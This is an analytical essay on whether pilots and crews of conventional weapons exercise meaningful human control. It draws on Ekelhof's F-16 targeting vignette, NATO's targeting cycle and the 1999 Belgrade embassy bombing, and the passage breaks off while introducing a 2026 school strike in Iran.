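# Human Control over Fighter Jets and Other Crewed Weapons before Autonomy

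## What meaningful human control is, and when control is only nominal

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of weapons. It requires that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. Diplomats, campaigners and scholars have argued about it since 2013, nearly always in relation to autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. But the standard is not limited to those weapons, and it can also be used to assess whether the crew of an ordinary bomber has meaningful control.

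In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, military targeting researcher Merel Ekelhof describes a fighter pilot attacking a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. The pilot cannot see the compound. A planning staff approved the target before take-off, a computer works out when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch when the computer indicates. Ekelhof finds arguments both for and against saying that the pilot controls the weapon. Pressing a switch on cue hardly looks like an informed and conscious decision. But the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target, and that may be enough control if the briefing was good enough.

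### Where the term came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. A minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of the law.

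Article 36 concluded that the pledge meant little until the government explained how much control it had in mind, and over what. The organisation itself called for human control over individual attacks. It said that operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. It also said that a human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In its view, setting the limits of a mission in advance was not enough, since somebody would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon.

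People soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. By 2014, when the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, people were applying it to whole weapon systems, to the functions of selecting and attacking targets, or to single attacks. The choice matters because a missile crew may have full control of its launcher but very little say over which aircraft the launcher's computer marks as hostile.

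UNIDIR thought the vagueness of "meaningful human control" tolerable because the law of war already contains terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, feared that the phrase would be a pleasant slogan that only shifted the argument to what "meaningful" means. They also saw two camps among its supporters. One treats human control as a design principle that helps weapons comply with existing law, while the other treats it as a further requirement, which a weapon could fail even while obeying every existing rule. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* argues against the second camp that the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather information about a target and a weapon's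 effects, so a demand for information adds nothing new. In 2025, Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still described the concept as vague and contested among lawyers.

### The assumption about weapons already in service

Most parties to the debate assumed that existing weapons are under meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch opens *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) by claiming that humans have always dictated how machines of war are used, and warns that technology may change this. Ekelhof noticed the same belief in the way states and campaigners speak of *maintaining* human control, which implies that it already exists.

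Horowitz and Scharre used the belief to test definitions of meaningful human control. They argued that a definition that condemns weapons in everyday, uncontroversial use is impractical and misses whatever is new about autonomy. They objected to a standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, proposed in 2014. It required full awareness of the target area, active thought with sufficient time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. They replied that nobody who throws a rock can call it back, and that nobody has had perfect, real-time knowledge of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

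This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a standard based on present practice cannot show that present practice falls short. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that a pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, although the pilot relies entirely on information from sensors and processors. Their method made that conclusion likely from the start. In a statement to the diplomatic talks, CNAS (2015) presented their findings only as an account of how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, listed as an open question how far current practice should shape expectations, given that human control over existing weapons already has limits. Testing the assumption that current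 practice provides meaningful control requires applying a definition to particular crews and weapons and allowing that some may fall short.

### Nominal control and three definitions

There is more agreement about what the standard excludes. Horowitz and Scharre use an example from Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons. Whenever a light bulb comes on, a person in a room must press a button that fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but has no say in anything that matters. Article 36 (2015) likewise told the British government that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Such control is nominal because the person performs the last required act but lacks the knowledge, time or power to decide differently.

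A pilot who fires on a radar contact also presses a button because a machine has displayed something. For Horowitz and Scharre, the difference is that the pilot first combines the sensor picture with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this engagement is lawful and appropriate. The distinction is fair, but an observer in the cockpit could not see it because the press looks the same either way. An investigator can establish whether the pilot would have known if the facts about the target had been different, and whether the pilot could then have acted differently.

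From their survey of weapons in use, Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Proper design and testing of the weapon, and proper training of its operators, give effective control over its use.

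The information requirement is deliberately modest, so not everyone in the chain needs the complete picture. A pilot sent against a planned target may rely on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who selected it, each of whom is accountable for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre add that this reliance must not become blind trust. It is hard to tell reliance from blind trust when the pilot has no independent view of the target.

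The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an act when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. In the military case, the "mechanism" includes all the software, hardware and organisation between a person and the eventual effect. This gives two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

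Tracking means that the whole arrangement responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Suppose a commander relies on some method to learn whether children are at a target. The method tracks the truth if it would report children when they are there and none when they are absent. The system must then act on the answer, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons for attacking no longer held. A good record is not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but somebody then noticed that it relied on snow in the background.

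Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using a system both understands what it can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do, no one person meets both conditions. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

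On this account the person in control need not be the operator. Control also does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, and is therefore guilty. Kozlovski argues that both conditions face a difficulty because reasons do not always favour a single course of action. The legal rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage, seems to be an example. Article 36 had already observed that nobody can explain at what point the harm becomes excessive. If the reasons leave the choice open, it is unclear what a system that tracked them would do.

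In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) draw on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of several accidents. They argue that operators must understand how the system makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation sufficiently, and be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of over-trusting it. Operators should also be able to abort. Bode and Watts accept that good design and limits on where and when people use a weapon contribute to control, but deny that either can make up for an operator who cannot do these things at the moment of use.

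Bode and Watts disagree with Horowitz and Scharre about defensive systems that can fire on incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a button press for each target. At least 30 countries have such systems. Much of the disagreement is about which moment of their use to examine. Horowitz and Scharre count the systems as under meaningful human control because people set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off. Bode and Watts look at the single engagement, and find that human control there has become meaningless in some situations.

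### Four questions for the operator

Applied to a particular operator, these definitions reduce to four questions, though the definitions do not give each question equal weight.

| Question | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did they know? | Enough about target, weapon and context to ensure a lawful act | What the system can do; the method of finding out must track the facts | How the system reaches its decisions, its weaknesses, and the situation |
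| How long did they have? | No separate requirement; the decision must be conscious | No separate requirement; people must be able to do their part in practice | Implied, since scrutiny takes time |
| Could they refuse or change the attack? | A judgement and not a reflex; recall after launch is unnecessary | The system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed | They can question the output and abort |
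| Could they foresee its effect? | Yes, through design, testing and training | At least one person can understand the possible effects | Partly, through knowledge of the system's weaknesses |

These three definitions leave the requirement of time more implicit than any other. The robot arms control committee explicitly demanded it, and Roff and Moyes list timely action and the potential for timely intervention among the key elements of control. Time deserves its own question because the answers to the other questions depend on it. An operator may have an excellent display and full authority to refuse, but too little time to use either in the few seconds before a missile arrives.

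Four bad answers would show that the operator's control was nominal, but a commander or planning staff might still have had control. Authorities disagree about whether that would be enough. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Asaro and others insist that a human operator decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Mark Roorda holds that a proper NATO targeting procedure can be enough with no human at the final stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since control can work at a distance in space and time, but they doubt that present procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. Roff and Moyes argue that control should run through design, use and accountability afterwards, but that an order from a strategic or operational headquarters cannot replace legal judgement of each attack at the tactical level. In a later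 piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalled that even the earliest version of the concept did not require physical control of the weapon. Ekelhof uses the term "distributed control" for control spread over many people, and sometimes technologies.

Military writers often describe the operator's role by reference to a loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the scheme that Bode and Watts take from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a person *in the loop* chooses the target, either unaided or from a list that a program suggests. A person *on the loop* responds to a target that the program has selected, by approving the attack or by vetoing it within a time limit. When the person is *out of the loop*, the program selects and attacks targets without human involvement. If a system runs at machine speed, a requirement for approval can become a timed veto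 in practice. The terms *automated* and *autonomous* describe the machine. An automated function runs through a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an autonomous one picks among programmed options according to what its sensors report. Even a simple machine such as a robot vacuum cleaner can be autonomous in this sense. Bode and Watts admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Neither set of terms measures the quality of control, since even the person watching the light bulb takes part in every shot.

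### Control over the decision and control over the effect

The word "control" causes much confusion because it can refer to either the decision to attack or the effect of the weapon. Control over the decision is a person's power to judge whether to attack a particular target, while control over the effect is how reliably the weapon hits what its users intended and nothing else. A pilot who dives on a bridge to aim an unguided bomb by eye can see a bus crossing and turn away, but if the pilot drops the bomb, it may well land among the houses on the bank. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb from above the clouds will probably hit the bridge but will not know about the bus. Asking which pilot has more control makes little sense without specifying which kind.

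Automating part of a weapon's operation need not reduce human control. During the Second World War, the US Navy introduced the Mark 14 gunsight, which automatically corrected for the distance an aircraft would travel before the gunner's fire reached it. The gunner still tracked the aircraft by hand, and Bode and Watts count this as a case where people kept meaningful control.

The components that Horowitz and Scharre propose cover both powers. Conscious decision and sufficient information concern the decision, while design and testing mostly concern the effect. A weapon could be well designed and tested while its operator lacked sufficient information and made no conscious decision, and evidence of accuracy alone would not reveal this. Accuracy does not guarantee the intended effect either. UNIDIR distinguishes predictable actions from predictable outcomes, because a system may behave exactly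 as its designers expect and still produce a surprising result in a particular place. A bomb that flies precisely to its coordinates has acted predictably, but if families have moved into the building since the planners last looked, it may kill people the planners did not know were there, and a better guidance system would not prevent that.

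## What the pilot decides in one F-16 bombing mission

In Ekelhof's example, from her post on the ICRC's blog, an F-16 carries JDAMs (Joint Direct Attack Munitions), bombs that use satellite and inertial navigation to steer themselves to coordinates loaded before release. A JDAM doesn't need a clear view or a laser beam to guide it, so the pilot can attack the compound despite the darkness, cloud and rain.

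Ekelhof describes her example mission as routine. It is deliberate targeting, which means attacking targets planned in advance, because a staff approved the compound before take-off. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody expected, or that the staff knew about but did not detect or select in time to plan for. Ekelhof says the two consist of largely the same steps and the difference is simply time.

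### The target package

Before take-off the pilot attends a briefing and studies a target package. For a planned attack it typically contains:

1. a description of the target, with all available knowledge about it;
2. the target's coordinates;
3. an estimate of the collateral damage, meaning the unintended harm to civilians and their property;
4. a recommendation of how many weapons to use and of what type, in this case JDAMs;
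5. the desired point of impact, which identifies where on the target to aim;
6. the weather forecast.

Several of these items come from other people's judgements. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, *Naval War College Review*, 2018) traces the weapon recommendation and the damage estimate to a stage at which specialists match weapons to targets already on an approved list. A commander uses the damage estimate to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, though Ekelhof stresses that the estimate is not certain. In the F-16 example, the staff rate the risk as low if the attack follows their precautions. The pilot is told this rating but had no part in producing it and cannot check it from above the clouds.

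### Six steps from find to assess

The pilot then carries out the mission in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. American and NATO forces use the same sequence, according to the book chapter *The Current Targeting Process*. It is the standard procedure for dynamic targets, but crews on planned missions also follow it because circumstances can change after planning ends. All six steps fall within the fifth of six phases in NATO's larger targeting cycle.

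To *find* a target usually means to discover it, but here the staff have already done that, and the coordinates are in the aircraft's system. The pilot only has to navigate to the weapon's envelope, the area from which the bomb can reach the compound.

In the *fix* step, a crew would normally point the aircraft's sensors at the target to confirm its identity. In this weather, and with a bomb that does not require a visual check, the pilot typically makes none and relies on the planning staff's identification. *Tracking* is meant to keep information about the target up to date, so it adds little for a compound, which does not move. People may come and go, but the pilot would not see them.

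In the *target* step, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander consider the law, policy, collateral damage and the danger to friendly forces, all before take-off. The pilot loads the coordinates into the aircraft, together with the course, angle and velocity at which the bomb should strike, and even this may happen on the ground. Commanders keep the authority to approve the attack at a high level if they are worried about collateral damage, and otherwise pass it down. Ekelhof reports that when the risk is low and the pilot cannot confirm the target by eye, it is not uncommon for the pilot to have permission to strike without asking again by radio. The pilot then has more formal discretion than on a riskier mission, but very little new information to base a decision on.

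In the *engage* step, a computer suggests the most effective time to release the bomb. Ekelhof places this computer in the bomb in one passage and in the F-16 in another, but the pilot's task is the same either way. The pilot consents to the release by pressing the weapon release switch, which aircrews call "pickling". The pilot does not need to line the aircraft up on a visible target, because after release the bomb tracks its position by satellite signals and steers to the coordinates.

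Last, the pilot helps to *assess* the damage. Often the crew can report only whether the bomb hit, and other people have to gather the remaining information. Ekelhof adds in the longer article that civilian harm may not be apparent after an air attack and that establishing it can require people on the ground. The pilot may therefore land without knowing whether the compound held anyone the planners had not expected.

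The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse whether the attack is lawful in any of these six steps. For that, the pilot relies on the superiors who prepared the briefing and validated the target. The pilot also relies on the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, but neither bears on whether anyone should attack the compound. The bomb will probably miss if the computer or the guidance fails, but it will probably hit the wrong building if the superiors have picked that building by mistake.

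### What the pilot knows and can refuse

The pilot knows a lot, but nearly all of it comes from other people. The package describes the compound, the weapon and the expected damage, which may well be enough to meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control. But if a family had taken shelter in the compound the day before and the staff had missed this, the package would be the same and the pilot would still see only cloud. The attack would go ahead unless somebody at headquarters found out and radioed the aircraft.

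Time is less of a problem. The pilot can think during the briefing and the flight out, which is far more time than a missile battery crew has when something is flying towards them. But extra time is useful mainly for finding things out, and the pilot would learn nothing about the compound by circling above the cloud for another hour.

The pilot can also refuse to drop the bomb. In Ekelhof's account, it stays on the aircraft until the pilot presses the switch, and a pilot could decline to press it if a system failed, if the loaded coordinates did not match the package, if headquarters called the attack off, or even on principle. But the pilot cannot tell without help that the compound has turned out to be something else, which is the information that would most often give a reason to refuse. *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, a UNIDIR report by Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi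 Paoli (2020), records that most people in the debate want human control to be more than the possibility of aborting at the last moment, which this pilot has.

The pilot does best on the last of the four questions, whether the operator could foresee the effect. The package and the settings in the aircraft specify the type of bomb, where it should hit and at what angle. Barring a malfunction, the pilot can predict what will happen to the building much better than a pilot who drops an unguided bomb by eye. The effect on people is harder to foresee, because the prediction is only as good as the staff's estimate of who is there.

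So this pilot has considerable control over the bomb's effect but only nominal control over the decision to attack this compound, because the pilot lacks independent knowledge of the target. This is true even though the pilot has plenty of time and is free to refuse.

### Whether the press is an informed decision

That verdict is right only if knowledge taken on trust counts for little, which is the point in dispute. In the ICRC post, Ekelhof gives two readings of the pilot's button press and does not choose between them. The pilot may only be responding to the computer's cue, or may be making an informed decision, because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target.

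Ekelhof quotes a background paper that Article 36 (2016) prepared for the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. In it, the organisation restated its objection to a person merely pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, and specified that the person does so "without cognitive clarity or awareness". The qualification matters because the F-16 pilot is not obviously unaware. Unlike the person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, the pilot knows what is supposed to be at the coordinates and what the bomb should do to it.

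The more generous reading has some merit. People know most things on somebody else's word, and nobody thinks a surgeon who relies on a laboratory report is acting blindly. But on this reading, whether the pilot makes an informed decision depends on the briefing, and the pilot cannot tell from the cockpit whether the briefing was good enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. If two pilots flew this mission on the same night with the same displays, one with a sound briefing and the other with an outdated one, only the first would be making an informed decision, and neither would know which of them it was.

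This has happened to real crews. The Dutch defence ministry's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) examines an attack by Dutch F-16s on a building in Mosul, Iraq. It concludes that the building was a legitimate military target given the information available at the time. The Netherlands depended on intelligence from its coalition partners, and nothing in that intelligence gave the Dutch reason to doubt what they had been told about civilians in or around the target. On what the ministry knows now, the building was not a legitimate target, because civilians lived in it. The victims were two men, four women and a child, from two families. Even without cloud, a pilot cannot see who lives in a building.

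Article 36's paper accepts reliance on information from a wider system of people and machines, as long as an informed judgement at some point combines an understanding of the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. It is hard to say where this happens in the F-16 mission. When the staff first develop and approve a target, they have not yet considered which weapon to use. By the time the pilot presses the switch, all the information is in the package, but nobody expects the pilot to weigh it again. The commander who assigns weapons to targets perhaps comes closest to making this judgement, but assigns them before take-off, and Article 36 points out that information about the surroundings becomes less accurate with time.

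A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) makes a related objection to the concept of meaningful control: a person can have everything needed to exercise it without being under any immediate obligation to do so, and following a checklist should not count. A pilot who verifies the coordinates, reaches the envelope and presses the button on cue is doing something quite close to following a checklist. One could reply that somebody did deliberate, but earlier and elsewhere. Ekelhof answers along these lines, suggesting that the pilot may be the wrong focus and that one should ask whether the military organisation as a whole ensures control over the critical decisions.

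### Missions where the pilot sees the target, or knows less about it

Some pilots would say that this account understates their role. Marselus (2005), in *Who Pushes the Pickle Button?*, argued that the final decision, and the moral responsibility for it, stay with the person who presses the switch. Marselus, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, was objecting to commanders who used new communications to direct individual attacks from a distance. His example is a vehicle marked with a red cross or red crescent. A commander watching infrared video at headquarters may not be able to make out the symbol, but a pilot can see it and call off the attack. The law of war requires attackers to cancel an attack if they realise that the target is not legitimate.

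The argument is strong for pilots who can see something that headquarters cannot, but Ekelhof's pilot has no such advantage. If Marselus is right that a pilot cannot be relieved of responsibility, the pilot on that night is responsible for a judgement that he or she had no independent way to make. Marselus himself quotes a warning that mistakes will follow if nobody can see the target.

In better weather, the pilot could make part of the decision even on a planned mission. In the fix step, the pilot could point a sensor at the compound, compare it with the description in the package, and abort if the compound looked wrong or a bus had just pulled up at the gate. The weather and the choice of weapon removed this check in Ekelhof's example, not the staff's planning of the attack.

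Dynamic missions can leave the pilot knowing much less. The briefing before take-off may give only the coordinates of an area and when to patrol it. When a target comes up, the pilot receives only the information needed to attack it effectively. According to Ekelhof, the pilot may not know what type of target it is or the reason for attacking it. The staff also have less time for analysis, and they are under constant pressure to reduce that time further because enemies have learned to hide and keep moving. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* describes the US Air Force's need to complete the six steps faster for this reason.

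But a dynamic mission can also leave identification entirely to the crew. On 3 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two F-15E crews were flying at night south of Baghdad when the air operations centre sent them the position of a possible target. One crew pointed an infrared sensor at it and saw a large group of self-propelled artillery. The two aircraft used up their laser-guided bombs on the artillery and called in F-16s and F-18s with satellite-guided weapons. The F-15E crews read out the coordinates, and the arriving pilots typed them into their computers. The F-16 pilots could attack without seeing the artillery themselves, relying on the coordinates and the F-15E crews' identification.

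How much the pilot decides therefore depends at least as much on whether the pilot can perceive the target, and whether others have left the pilot anything to decide about it, as on whether the target is deliberate or dynamic. A pilot sent to unexplained coordinates at short notice is worse informed than the one in Ekelhof's example, who had a package to study. The F-15E crew who found the guns were far better placed to decide than either pilot.

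### How Ekelhof built the case

Ekelhof's mission is a vignette, with no date, location or named pilot. Little published work describes what aircrew do, so she took most of the cockpit detail from interviews. For the wider research, which the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned, she spoke to over fifty military practitioners of several nationalities. They included targeting specialists, operators, planners, intelligence officers, weapons specialists, commanders and legal advisers, according to her *Naval War College Review* article. She also took part in targeting courses, wargames and conferences, and observed exercises and simulations. She did this because doctrine has to be interpreted in each situation, so reading it does not show how people apply it.

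This is good evidence about procedure but weaker evidence about how pilots think, because only some of the fifty flew aircraft and their accounts can't be checked against a particular flight. The vignette also comes from Western practice and NATO doctrine, and other air forces may divide the work differently.

The choice of conditions matters more, because nearly all of them reduce what is left for the pilot to judge. It is night, the sky is overcast, the bomb follows coordinates, the target is fixed, the staff approved it beforehand and the risk to civilians is low. One such mission is enough to refute the idea that having a person in the cockpit guarantees that a person judges the target at the moment of attack, but it cannot show how common such missions are. Ekelhof calls her example routine and one of several possible ones, but gives no figures.

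Dutch experience suggests that the dependence on other people's intelligence extends beyond this example. Besides the attack in Mosul, the Dutch bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, also in Iraq, in 2015, killing at least 70 civilians. According to NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths*, a commission of inquiry found that the attack relied heavily on limited American intelligence. But these cases concern what the staff and the crews knew, and they do not show how often a pilot presses the switch without seeing anything.

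Ekelhof (2015) had already written in a Dutch article that human control was declining in current systems, while arguing that it survives within the targeting process in forms that are sometimes harder to recognise. She adapted the 2018 blog post from an unfinished article, evidently the one published the next year in *Global Policy*. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) reaches the same main conclusion as the post, that meaningful human control is not the only or the best way to describe the human role.

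The post and the article's abstract differ a little in emphasis. The post starts from a loose consensus that all weapons need some form of human involvement, for which "meaningful human control" is the most popular of several labels. According to the abstract, the consensus is that all weapons should be under meaningful human control, but nobody knows what this means in practice. The post is mainly about how to describe the human role and the effect of autonomy on targeting, though it ends with a warning that rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. The abstract includes the governance of autonomous weapons in its main conclusion.

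The post introduces the idea of distributed control only after describing the F-16 mission. By December 2019, the idea was in the title of her doctoral dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (Ekelhof, 2019). The dissertation also widened the subject from human control to legal compliance in targeting, and people who never enter a cockpit do much of that work.

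## How the choice of target moved from aircrew to a planning staff

For most of history, targeting meant destroying the enemy forces and equipment in front of the soldiers. Ekelhof traces the modern meaning to the First World War, when armies began to use aircraft. An aircraft can reach railways, depots and factories far behind the front, but its crew cannot tell from the air which of them matters most. Staffs gradually took over that choice. In the Second World War, staffs picked the factories and cities that heavy bombers attacked, while fighter pilots still roamed behind the lines and shot at whatever trains and lorries they found.

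Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, an American intelligence official whom Ekelhof quotes, dates another step in this shift to the early 2000s. By then, aircraft could carry many small precision weapons, and staffs could pass new information about targets to crews within minutes. A single flight could strike many more targets than before, and somebody on the ground had to research each one.

### The six phases of NATO's targeting cycle

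NATO's cycle starts after a political decision. The North Atlantic Council, in which every member state has a representative, decides that military intervention is necessary. It sets the objectives, the limits and the broad sets of targets that forces may attack, such as air defences or military supplies. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, must ask for approval to attack anything outside these sets. The work then goes through six phases:

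1. **Objectives and guidance.** The commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks, with any restrictions on collateral damage.
2. **Target development.** Staff research possible targets, check them and produce a prioritised list.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists recommend a weapon or a non-lethal means for each target and estimate the collateral damage.
4. **Decision and assignment.** The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, maritime or special operations forces.
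5. **Mission planning and execution.** The assigned force goes through similar steps in more detail and then carries out the attack. Everything the F-16 pilot does from find to assess belongs here.
6. **Assessment.** Staff judge whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and the commander adjusts the objectives accordingly.

The phases overlap in practice, and staff often return to an earlier one. Deliberate targeting normally takes 24 to 72 hours and dynamic targeting takes a day or less, according to *A choking(?) engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022). The research behind a target can take far longer.

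### How a target gets onto the list

Target development begins with analysis, in which staff study a whole enemy system, such as air defences or fuel supply, to find the parts on which the rest depends. This can take many months and may require outside experts. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a misplaced bomb could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant beyond repair. Planners may therefore prefer a non-lethal method, but few people in NATO know much about such methods. Staff should ideally do this research in peacetime, but studying a country as a set of targets is politically awkward when there is no conflict with it. NATO members have more than once run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting a campaign, including in Libya in 2011, and then mostly reacted to events.

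In *vetting*, staff check that the intelligence is correct and that the target does for the enemy what the analysts think it does. They have to repeat this check because the use of a place can change. Insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre and then leave, and a week later local people may have started to come back.

In *validation*, staff ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They ask whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, what collateral damage the attack might cause, and what would happen if nobody attacked the target. They also coordinate with other operations and agencies so that, for example, aircraft do not bomb a building that friendly troops are about to enter.

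The air, land, maritime and special operations commands then *nominate* validated targets for the joint target list, which contains every known target that forces might attack during the campaign. Before forces may attack a target on the list, staff still have to clear it against the law, the rules of engagement and the restrictions that individual NATO members place on their own forces.

The last function is *prioritisation*. A working group reviews the targets several times and presents them to a board, where the commander sits with legal and political advisers and representatives of the different forces and nations. The commander approves or rejects each target, or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence. Approved targets go on a shorter, prioritised list, which specialists use in phase 3 to choose weapons.

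Staff receive legal advice long before anyone plans a flight. They address the law during validation and in the clearances after nomination, and a legal adviser sits on the board. Staff consider the risk of collateral damage from phase 1 onwards, but they make the formal estimate mainly in phase 3 because it depends on the weapon. In phase 5 the attacking force must again take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

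All of these checks rely on the intelligence about the target. If an analyst has mistaken one building for another, the lawyer's advice and the damage specialist's estimate of the harm may be careful and still rest on that mistake. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that targeting is 85 to 90 percent an intelligence job. She leaves open whether the figure is accurate, and it is unclear whether it refers to hours, people or decisions. She is more confident that intelligence staff have a vital and often decisive role, although military writers usually describe their work as "support".

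### The thesis of distributed control

Ekelhof bases her thesis of distributed control on this division of work. In her ICRC post, she argues that the debate assumes one ultimate decision, the pull of the trigger, whereas in practice many people make critical decisions at different times. Some of those decisions have no direct causal link to the use of a weapon. She therefore asks whether the military organisation, and not the pilot alone, controls the critical decisions. Meaningful human control could still be the standard for what is acceptable, but people would have to apply it to the whole process.

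Research on drone strikes provides some evidence for this view. Ekelhof cites a finding by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American institute, that reducing civilian casualties from drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not simply on the aircraft. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, holds that such a process can be enough without a human at the final stage, provided that humans still decide when and how to use the weapon, given the circumstances at the time.

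The thesis is both a description and a standard. The description, that people outside the cockpit make most of the decisions about a planned target, is hard to dispute. But an organisation can spread decisions among many people and still control them badly. One test of its control is whether it would have called off the attack if the target had been something other than what planners believed, as it was on two occasions.

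### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five JDAMs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about twenty other people. The bombs hit the building at the coordinates the crew had received. But the planners had meant to attack the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms-trading agency, about 300 metres away.

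George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to the House intelligence committee in July 1999. The CIA had proposed the target, although it did not normally put together target packages with coordinates for particular buildings. Its officers had the right street address for the procurement agency but did not know where on the street it was. One officer tried to locate it using three maps, none of which showed the procurement agency or the embassy's current location. The officer used a method that soldiers learn for estimating the position of a distant object from known points, and compared the address with nearby street numbers. This method gives an approximate position, which may be good enough for a foot patrol but not for a bomb, and it led the officer to the embassy.

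Other staff then reviewed the target and missed the mistake. They checked it against databases that were supposed to list embassies and other places that aircraft must not hit. The Chinese had moved their embassy to this site in 1996, but the databases still gave the old address, so the reviewers found no embassy at or near the coordinates. Satellite images showed a large building without flags or other markings that would have identified it. American diplomats had visited the new embassy several times, but nobody consulted them about the target.

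One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement agency and telephoned a contact on the military staff to say so. The officer did not know it was an embassy, and the target stayed on the list despite the warning.

The B-2 crew had even less chance of noticing. They were flying at night and at high altitude, with bombs that steer to coordinates. Looking down would not have helped much, since analysts with satellite images and plenty of time had already mistaken the embassy for an office building. If the crew had checked the coordinates in the aircraft against their orders, the two would have matched. Only somebody who knew Belgrade, or had a recent diplomatic directory, could have told them that the orders were wrong.

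Tenet concluded that the method of locating the target was badly flawed, that the databases had the embassy in the wrong place, and that reviewers caught neither mistake. The Chinese government was not convinced. In October 1999 *The Observer*, a British newspaper, cited unnamed military sources in reporting that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav army signals. American and British officials denied this, and no official inquiry has confirmed it. If the newspaper was right, somebody in the organisation controlled the decision and hid it from nearly everyone else, but the crew did not control it on either account.

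The Belgrade bombing therefore supports Ekelhof's description, because everything that decided which building the bombs would hit happened before the crew took off. But on Tenet's account, planners who wanted to avoid embassies attacked one, so the process did not respond to the facts that mattered to them. The whole arrangement, not only the pilot's part in it, therefore failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. The planning process in 1999 differed in detail from NATO's present doctrine, and the United States planned its B-2 missions through a separate national channel, but the basic order of proposing, checking and approving a target was the same.

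### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon had still not released its report in mid-October, although officials said it had been almost complete for months. Outsiders know about the findings mainly from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials.

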